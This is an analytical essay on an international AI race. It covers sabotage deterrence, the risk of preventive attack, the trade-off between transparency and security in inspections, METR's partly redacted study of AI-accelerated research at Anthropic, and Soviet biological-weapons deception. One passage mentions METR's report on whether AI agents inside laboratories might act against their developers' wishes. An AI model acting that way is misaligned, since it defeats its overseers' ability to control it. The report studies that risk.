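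Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage might not deter a state even if sabotage works. A state that halts its own programme loses roughly what it would lose in a successful attack, so it may as well continue and hope that no attack succeeds.

In an invented example, a programme is worth 100 to the state if nobody interferes, and nothing if the state stops it or a rival destroys it. If the state declares the programme, there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival will destroy it, so declaring is worth 40. If the state hides it, there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival will find and destroy it, so hiding is worth 70.

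The rival could make the threat harsher by also attacking things unrelated to AI. Suppose this does the state a further 100 in damage whenever the rival attacks. Declaring is then worth −20, which is worse than stopping, but hiding is still worth 40. Stopping would be better than hiding only if the extra damage exceeded about 233, more than twice the value of the programme. MIRI similarly argues that if sabotage can't guarantee that a project fails, the threat has to extend to wider punishment, with a much greater risk of escalation.

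In this example, deterring disclosure takes a much smaller threat than deterring the programme, because the rival attacks any programme it learns about and is more likely to learn about a declared one. If the rival attacked only hidden programmes, declaring would be worth 100 and the state would declare. But a declared breakthrough may frighten a rival just as much as a hidden one, so the state would need a strong reason to believe a promise to leave declared programmes alone.

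MIRI's doubts about sabotage also weaken the motive for secrecy. If an attack would delay the laboratory by only a few weeks, fear of sabotage is a poor reason to hide a breakthrough, though the government might still fear what would follow the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Protecting a project diverts money and time from research, and the threat of attack may push developers towards less risky methods. Other states would also learn something if a rival fortified its data centres and refused to talk. They note that the most advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily.

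That makes the threat more convincing when a state can exploit a breakthrough only by building something conspicuous. A government that needed a huge new data centre for its automated researchers would have trouble hiding it, and might give up the plan. If it could use the breakthrough at a declared site that looked as busy as before, it could avoid the threat by keeping quiet.

### Acting on a weak sign

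A rival that hears nothing still has to interpret whatever evidence it has. Suppose it puts the chance of a covert breakthrough at 5 per cent, as in the silent year above. Its intelligence service then reports a warning sign, perhaps that several well-known researchers have stopped publishing. Such a sign appears in 80 per cent of cases with a covert breakthrough and 10 per cent of cases without one.

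In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a covert breakthrough, and 40 of those would produce the sign. So would 95 of the other 950 cases. The probability of a covert breakthrough when the sign appears would therefore be 40 in 135, or about 30 per cent. An attack based on the sign would be a mistake more than two times out of three.

Whether the rival attacks anyway depends on what it stands to lose. Attacking is the better choice when p × e × L is greater than C. Here p is the probability of a breakthrough, e is the chance that an attack on a real breakthrough succeeds, L is the rival's loss if there is a breakthrough and it does nothing, and C is what it loses by attacking, whether or not there is a breakthrough.

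| Loss from an unanswered breakthrough, as a multiple of the cost of attacking | Probability above which attacking pays, if attacks always succeed | The same, if attacks succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | attacking never pays |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% |

At a probability of 30 per cent, a state that would lose three times the cost of an attack should wait. If it would lose ten times the cost, it should attack, even with only a 50 per cent chance of success. A state in the last row should attack even if no warning sign appears, provided attacks always succeed, because the probability is still about 1.2 per cent. A rival's decisive advantage might push a government towards this row, since it could permanently lose everything it cares about. But if the rival has nuclear weapons, the cost of attacking may be just as terrible, which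 would move the government back near the top of the table.

Better monitoring could reduce false alarms, but on a fixed budget it would then miss more breakthroughs. *The Strategy of Conflict*, the 1960 book in which Schelling reprinted his paper, describes a warning system that can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or an attacking plane for a seagull. Changing the criteria to reduce one error generally increases the other. Suppose the rival in the example acted only on a stronger sign, one that appears in 50 per cent of cases with a covert breakthrough and 2 per cent of cases without one. The probability of a breakthrough after a warning would be about 57 per cent, but the rival would miss half the covert breakthroughs.

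Waiting for more evidence helps a great deal. A second, independent sign of the same kind would raise the probability from 30 to 77 per cent, and its absence would lower it to about 9 per cent. A government with a year to spare should therefore look again. If it thinks the leader needs only weeks, it may feel that it can't wait, so a short breakout time makes attacks on weak evidence more likely.

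The rival's 5 per cent starting figure also depends on how much the leader fears attack. If that fear grows and makes the leader more secretive, the rival might raise the figure to 10 per cent, and the same warning sign would then mean a 47 per cent chance of a breakthrough. This would make the rival more willing to strike, which would give the leader more reason to hide. This is the AI version of Schelling's spiral, and it can happen even without a breakthrough.

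### How likely a preventive attack is

None of this establishes that governments would go to war over AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at the American think tank RAND, work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) is low in absolute terms. By AGI, they mean AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks.

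A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, lists four factors that affect the decision to attack (quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*): the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to L, e and C in the example above. The fourth also affects the loss, since a rival's lead is less frightening if the rival seems unlikely to use it.

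On this analysis, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a trailing state has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Leaders would also have to believe that they could attack without starting a general war that might be as ruinous as falling behind. These conditions are demanding, and a government would have to believe that nearly all of them held.

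Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons to doubt that a rival would attack, including that leaders may dismiss AGI as science fiction and that the likely target has nuclear weapons. The first reason now looks weaker. They quote President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins, though a slogan is weak evidence that he expects a decisive military advantage.

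The military advantages may also be smaller than people fear. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't make it possible to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a first strike. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that if policymakers expect only limited gains on the battlefield, they will have less incentive to hide their progress and less reason to attack.

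But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Even if Fearon is correct about first strikes, a frightened government might still attack. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that in a crisis, even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force.

Burdette and Demelash also find that states are relatively more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The state catching up would then be the one in danger, so it would have reason to hide how close it was. The leader might also hide its lead to avoid sabotage. A transparency regime designed on the assumption that only leaders had something to hide would miss concealment by those catching up.

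Leaders can protect themselves without hiding a breakthrough, for example by spreading their computing over many hardened data centres so that no single attack would do much damage. The RAND study recommends this, and RAND's 2026 "AGI Rideout" strategy also relies on making AI infrastructure more resilient. Such protection should reduce the fear that drives secrecy. But Mueller's list of defences includes concealing AGI facilities as well as hardening them, and a rival could struggle to tell hardening from concealment. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against some kinds of hardening because other states might see them as a drastic escalation.

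*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could try to convince its adversaries that it would not use an AI advantage to dominate them. They might need only enough confidence to see war as the greater risk. A promise alone would hardly give them that confidence, so the United States would probably have to let them check some of its work with its most advanced systems.

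## Why an inspection can give away what it checks

A rival's inspectors who visit the laboratory in the scene to find out how fast it works may also find out why it works that fast, and they will know which buildings to hit if their government later decides to attack. In this transparency–security trade-off, access that proves compliance also reveals secrets a rival can exploit. Coe and Vaynman treat it as the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their arms.

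### A floor and a ceiling on openness

In their model, monitoring has to be close enough to deter cheating but limited enough not to arm the inspector. The compliance condition sets the floor, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The ceiling, their security requirement, is

1 + δR(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

R(τ) is what a conflict would be worth to the rival once it has learned everything that monitoring reveals at detection probability τ. The other symbols are as in the compliance condition. The right-hand side is everything the two states have to divide. The left-hand side is the sum of what each could get by leaving the deal. The rival could use what it has learned in an attack or an arms build-up, and the monitored state could shut the inspectors out and arm openly. The 1 is the current period, which the states have already divided. If the left-hand side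 is larger, no offer keeps both states in the deal.

The invented numbers from the earlier example show how the floor and ceiling can cross. Suppose the rival can detect nothing without access, and each 10-percentage-point increase in detection probability improves its prospects in a conflict by 0.2 and worsens the other side's by the same amount.

| Chance of success in one period (λ) | Lowest detection probability that deters cheating | Highest detection probability that is safe |
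|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 15% | about 78% |
| 0.2 | about 45% | about 53% |
| 0.25 | about 69% | about 40% |
| 0.34 | none is high enough | about 17% |

Above a λ of about 0.21, no level of openness satisfies both requirements. The last row is the covert project from the earlier example after its researchers start doing four periods' work in one. The speed-up raises the floor because a faster project needs closer watching. It also lowers the ceiling, because a state that could arm quickly in the open will stay in the deal only for a larger share, which leaves less to keep the rival from exploiting what it has seen. (The table holds the collapse values at 4, as before, so its first two rows are only illustrative.)

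The amount that monitoring reveals is a guess here, and it affects the result considerably. If inspectors learned half as much, the floor and ceiling would cross at about 0.28. If they learned nothing beyond compliance, the limit would be 0.41, as in the earlier example.

### What states have agreed to inspect

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the trade-off between transparency and security. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspectors. An aircraft factory could switch from civilian to military planes, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Limits on aircraft or armies would have required inspections, which Britain opposed.

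Britain's main worry was that inspectors would see how little it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". France was relying on a British guarantee against German attack and might have stopped believing in it. A state that trails in AI could refuse inspectors for the same reason, and its rival might well take the refusal as a sign of a hidden breakthrough. (Coe and Vaynman read Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors in a similar way.)

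A 1951 CIA report described the same dilemma: more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. A proposed freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964. The similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, and by then satellites could check compliance without anyone's permission.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty did need inspectors, because the missiles it covered were on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then decided that it couldn't accept them on its own soil. The treaty relied on a narrower arrangement. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought the remaining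 risk was acceptable. So the trade-off depends partly on how negotiators design an inspection, and a clever design can make a previously impossible deal possible.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases to cover different periods and weapons. The cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement, but not how often it is the deciding obstacle.

### Where AI data centres fall

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study a wider set of 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves, and rate each on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they see more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

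| | Few uses | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". Missile silos belong at the top left because they are large, stay in place and don't look like civilian launch sites. Biotechnology belongs in the dead zone because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome, and Daley adds that talks on inspecting for biological weapons failed partly because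 of ordinary political disputes, including over export controls.

Daley thinks AI computing doesn't fit neatly with either silos or biotechnology, but falls somewhere between them. A large cluster is easy to see, but it may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day. AI computing therefore seems closer to biotechnology by Vaynman and Volpe's own definitions. They ask whether an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and seeing the building doesn't help much with that. They also consider how quickly a technology can be converted from one use to the other, and a data centre can be converted by loading different software.

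A treaty can avoid part of the difficulty by ignoring the purpose of a training run. Daley's reference case requires a state to declare every run above a size threshold, so monitors need only measure its size. Integration is still a problem. To establish that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might want chip inventories, network traffic, records of how busy the chips were and details of the training. They could learn from these how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

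### Proving that an insight exists, or doesn't

So far, the secrets at risk have been incidental to what the inspectors came to check. With a breakthrough in AI research, the secret may be the thing they need to check. A missile inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but someone who understands an algorithmic insight well enough to confirm that it works can probably use it.

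Some insights take only a few sentences to explain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. Participants said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The study found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. A thief has to do some work to use an insight, whereas a model can be run as soon as its weights are stolen, but the insight may improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

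An insight is much less useful to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but there would be little reason to sign a treaty with a rival that lacked them. How long the rival would have taken to find the idea itself matters more. The leader loses little if the rival would have found it within weeks anyway. But if the rival would have needed years, inspectors who brought the idea home after a few months would wipe out most of the leader's advantage.

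A state that admits to a breakthrough can demonstrate the results while hiding the method. A state that denies having one has no results to demonstrate, so to satisfy a suspicious rival it would have to open its research notes, code and internal discussions widely enough to show that they don't contain the insight. This would expose every other insight they do contain. An honest state with no breakthrough may therefore have to reveal more than a state that has one and says so.

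Good security makes inspection harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people have the complete picture, and their strictest measures include isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel. But an inspector needs that complete picture to establish how far a laboratory has come.

### What Anthropic withheld

One outside evaluation gives some idea of how this works in practice. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. METR also interviewed roughly 15 employees.

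METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the team wasn't unanimous and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Scores on a composite index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

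The point about compute is the most worrying for a transparency regime. Inspectors counting computation under a treaty would have seen the company's training compute roughly follow the trend everyone expected, while its progress doubled.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR found some of them hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to leave out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also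 dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

A rival government would want much the same list, because it bears on how long a lead might last. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and suggests that Congress should subpoena the company to see the full report, which a foreign government could not do.

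Small differences in wording also mattered. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a treaty required states to report when their research had doubled in speed, a government could use evidence like this to defend an answer of "not yet", and its rival would have no way to dispute it.

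None of this means that Anthropic was hiding the speed-up. It gave METR a great deal of access, and METR kept control of its own conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. A state would have the same motive and more at stake, and it would be dealing with its rival's inspectors, whereas Anthropic let METR see the evidence and withheld it only from everyone else.

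METR had run into much less of this earlier in the year, when it studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Except where METR noted otherwise in the report, the companies redacted nothing further that was important to its conclusions. The two exercises differ in other ways, but the trade-off would lead us to expect this contrast, because the earlier one examined whether models behave badly and the later one examined how a company makes progress.

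Even in that easier case, where the evaluators had the companies' cooperation and weren't trying to steal anything, the companies' right to redact hindered the work. METR had to be ready to justify each piece of information it wanted to publish by its connection to the risk under study, so it wrote narrow questions. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training in detail and then follow up on whatever looked odd. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small group within METR could discuss the material, and when its members could talk to more colleagues, they encountered many considerations that were new to them.

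### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that the trade-off can get worse as monitoring technology improves. A state that fears what a rival might infer from its data shares less of it, so the rival is less sure that the state is complying. Better analysis, much of it done by AI, can recover some of that certainty, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data. Regular reports of chip use might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a pattern of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. The rival can also store the data and analyse it again later with newer systems. The monitored state therefore assumes the worst and restricts access further, while the rival asks for more.

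Domestic politics adds to the pressure. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. American opponents of a full ban could also point out, correctly, that a large enough underground cavity would muffle an explosion, and they could choose assumptions that made this kind of concealment sound easy. Daley expects similar arguments over a compute threshold, with every imaginable evasion becoming a reason to demand more access.

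Better analysis lets inspectors catch more with the same access, but it also makes that access more revealing. Whether the room for a deal between the floor and the ceiling grows or shrinks depends on which effect is larger. Daley gives good reasons to worry about the second effect but doesn't measure either. The INF sensor is a case where a technical improvement helped.

His remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability. Monitoring should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the monitored state should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they shouldn't see would not be enough. A technical body would test how much information each method leaks, including when someone repeats a query many times or combines the results with other data.

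Daley acknowledges that this is far from working between hostile states. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but a whole treaty would involve much more. A zero-knowledge protocol, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing why it is true, can limit what its own messages disclose, but only under stated assumptions. No safeguard inside the treaty can control what intelligence agencies work out from other sources. Daley hopes only to slow the loop. In the invented example, the filter would have to remove about four-fifths of what monitoring gives away before any level of openness could sustain a deal after the fourfold speed-up.

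A filter also needs questions written in advance. It might one day safely answer "Did any training run exceed the threshold?", but a breakthrough could be something the negotiators never thought of. Inspectors limited to the agreed questions would be in a worse position than METR was with its narrow ones. Plan A, a proposal by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, would avoid this by having the United States and China let each other see practically all their AI research except the model weights. Nobody would have to guess what to look for, but a government whose laboratory had just made a breakthrough would be handing it to its rival.

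## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, so it avoids the conflict between inspection and secrecy. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and signed it, but was already violating it when it took effect in March 1975. Western governments suspected this for over a decade but couldn't prove it.

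The treaty grew out of an American decision, announced in November 1969, to end the country's offensive biological weapons programme. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, which earlier talks had always combined with chemical ones. Its draft banned research and provided for on-site verification. Moscow opposed the idea until 1971, and the text it then negotiated with Washington left out both the research ban and on-site verification (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now.

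Washington presumably found this easy to accept because it had already given up its biological weapons. The treaty required little more of it, and any Soviet compliance was a gain. An AI agreement would start from a different position, since neither rival has given anything up.

### The decision of 1971

At the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed, the Soviet Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the country's own programme. Soviet leaders were therefore already planning to break the treaty when they signed it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by the American biological weapons specialists Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, gives the fullest account of what followed. According to CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where Leitenberg worked, the book draws on Central Committee papers, declassified Western documents,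 and interviews with Soviet scientists and managers.

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation the government set up in 1973 and presented as civilian. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the rest. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the 2012 history, puts the number of staff at 65,000. At least seven or eight of the plants existed to start production on order if a major war with the United States seemed likely. The civilian front was believable partly because medicine and weapons use much of the same equipment, which is why Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in their dead zone.

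American disarmament may have made cheating more attractive, because the value of a new capability (W in the compliance condition) is higher when the other side has nothing like it. But it's hard to see how much the Soviet Union expected to gain. Its biological weapons couldn't reach any of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China, and an attack on NATO risked nuclear retaliation.

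The programme dated from 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. After four decades, the institutions involved also had their own reasons to continue it, and genetic engineering now gave their scientists something new to offer. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, General Staff officers and officials of the commission that oversaw the arms industry.

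Soviet officials may also have believed that the United States was cheating. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After the 1969 announcement, a double agent passed on the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive work. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971. The operation ended by mid-1971, roughly six months before the Central Committee made its decision.

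Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, raised the possibility that it had backfired (*Polyakov's Run*, 2000). The 2012 history called it a serious mistake that may have strengthened Soviet belief in American cheating, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The history also said the deception may have led to the huge expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In his 2014 summary, Leitenberg concluded, after interviewing former officials and senior scientists, that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

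Both could be right if the false reports influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union prepared to make but not whether it would cheat. Leitenberg also points out that the Central Committee papers never mention the deception. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The interviews seem more persuasive, because people who had run an illegal programme had good reason to blame American deception if they could.

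Soviet intelligence found no American offensive programme in the two decades after 1971, but the treaty gave the United States no way to prove that it didn't have one.

### Sverdlovsk

The first public sign of the Soviet programme was an accidental outbreak of anthrax that killed at least 68 people in April and May 1979 in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. The first reports emerged that October, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies said the victims had breathed in spores from a military laboratory in the city.

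The meat story was plausible because people do catch anthrax from infected livestock, and it was hard to check because foreigners couldn't go to the city and ask questions. Officials kept to it for about ten years.

Washington had also damaged its own credibility. In 1981 it accused Soviet-backed forces of spreading a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others showed that the samples were bee droppings. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) called the evidence for both the yellow rain and Sverdlovsk charges largely discredited. The American government was right about Sverdlovsk. Meselson had gone to Moscow to ask about the outbreak, a trip described in his *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986), and at the time he found the Soviet explanation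 plausible.

Meselson changed his mind when the evidence became available. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues interviewed victims' families. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) drew attention to newly published evidence that the dead had inhaled the spores, which ruled out meat as the cause of their illness.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, then worked out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city, whereas bad meat would have made people ill wherever traders had sold it. Livestock had died further south along the same line, and the wind had blown from the north shortly before the outbreak. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab* quoted Meselson as calling this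 "definitive proof".

An epidemiologist with the victims' addresses and a weather report could have drawn that map in 1979, but it took fifteen years because the Soviet government controlled access to the city, the doctors and the families.

Even an early map would have shown only that a military laboratory had released anthrax. The Convention allows defensive research, so an accident at one laboratory didn't prove that the country had an illegal programme, let alone one with 65,000 staff. To prove that, the West needed someone who knew what the laboratories were for.

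### The defectors and the first visits

David Kelly, a British microbiologist who was an inspector on all the visits described below, said the United States and Britain had an impressive catalogue of intelligence on the programme by the mid-1980s. In Kelly (2002), *The Trilateral Agreement*, he says it still took a defector to get the attention of the two countries' leaders.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. Three weeks earlier, American scientists had met their Soviet counterparts in Moscow to discuss biological arms control, and had visited a military medical institute in Leningrad (*Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences* (1989)). Pasechnik could tell the British what no official visit had revealed, including how large Biopreparat was and what it was trying to make.

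Western leaders didn't act on it at once. President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta that December and didn't mention the subject. They had German reunification to discuss, and Gorbachev's hold on power was weakening.

Internal papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how the Soviet government prepared for the questions it now expected. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry backed down the next day.

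The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. (Leitenberg dates it to mid-March, but Hoffman has the notes of the Soviet official who received it, so May seems more likely.) On 15 May, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a selective and misleading account of the programme.

Accounts also differ on how much Gorbachev knew before then. Leitenberg says that Politburo papers prove Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme while denying it to foreign leaders, and that discussion of it had begun by November 1986. Hoffman is more cautious about the period before Zaikov's letter. Both describe officials who lied to their own leaders as well as to foreigners.

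Between May 1990 and July 1991, Western leaders and senior officials raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as many as fifteen times. Shevardnadze's talking points for a meeting with the American secretary of state in August 1990 included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs, he alluded to the episode and wrote that lying is always unproductive.

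Gorbachev agreed to let a joint American and British team visit Biopreparat, and in January 1991 the team went to four institutes that Pasechnik had known well. The two sides first had to negotiate how long each visit would last, what the visitors could see, how they could record it and which vaccinations they needed. This gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one site, officials closed parts of the main research building, supposedly because of quarantine rules. At another, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The visits made the team more suspicious.

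A Soviet team toured four American sites that December. It saw derelict equipment from before 1969 and claimed that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. Kelly sees this as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, was part of the Soviet side during these visits. He defected to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He had a broader view of the organisation than Pasechnik, and he confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors before and during the visits.

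In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Russian President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted under American pressure that there had been an offensive biological weapons programme and that it had continued until that March. No superpower had ever admitted to violating a post-war arms control treaty so completely. Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it, but according to Leitenberg he did neither.

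### The trilateral inspections

New defectors reported that the work was continuing, so the US, UK and Russian governments tried to settle the matter with a joint statement in September 1992. The statement recorded Moscow's assurances that it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent. Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. Access to military sites soon became the main subject of the talks. Leitenberg reads the statement as a promise to open those sites too, while Kelly describes a firm commitment only for the civilian ones.

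The first exercise, in November 1992, was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, with Western observers. In practice, the observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry concluded that the institute was currently doing nothing wrong.

Visits to four Russian sites followed, from 5 to 16 October 1993 and from 10 to 21 January 1994, according to dates the British government later gave Parliament. Russia defined a site by its legal status, so when an institute shared its grounds with another organisation that the visitors wanted to see, Russia would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up one of their other sites. Even so, three of the four sites had features that pointed to weapons work after 1975.

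Russia insisted on visiting Western sites in return. In early 1994 its inspectors visited two owned by the American drug company Pfizer, one of them a disused weapons plant from the Second World War. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to compromise any commercial secrets, but Pfizer was so worried that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the inspectors in. The episode alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry, whose hostility later contributed to Washington's rejection of a verification agreement for the Convention. An AI regime would be vulnerable to the same kind of opposition, because its inspectors would mostly be visiting private companies.

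The three sides also agreed on rules for future visits, which limited each visit to two days and restricted what inspectors could enter. They had planned to exchange confidential accounts of their past programmes. The Americans and British gave theirs in April 1994, but Russia provided nothing until October, and then much less than they had hoped. The talks petered out, ending with a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state in April 1996 that received no answer. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the process. Kelly also faults Russia, but adds that all three sides lacked the resolve to continue.

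The inspectors never entered the Russian military laboratories. Kelly considered Biopreparat peripheral to the programme, so years of diplomacy had gained access mainly to the less important part. He concluded that the visits had confirmed what Western intelligence already believed but had not produced conclusive evidence.

Kelly's account also gives some reason to doubt arrangements that let the host limit what inspectors see to protect unrelated secrets. These worked at Evans Medical, a British vaccine company that had nothing to hide and could easily show it. They failed in Russia because they depend on a great deal of cooperation, and inspectors who already distrusted their hosts grew more suspicious with each restriction. Daley's proposed filter is meant to be more trustworthy than a host's word, but a government that had already caught its rival lying might still be suspicious of whatever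 the filter held back.

### The Convention since then

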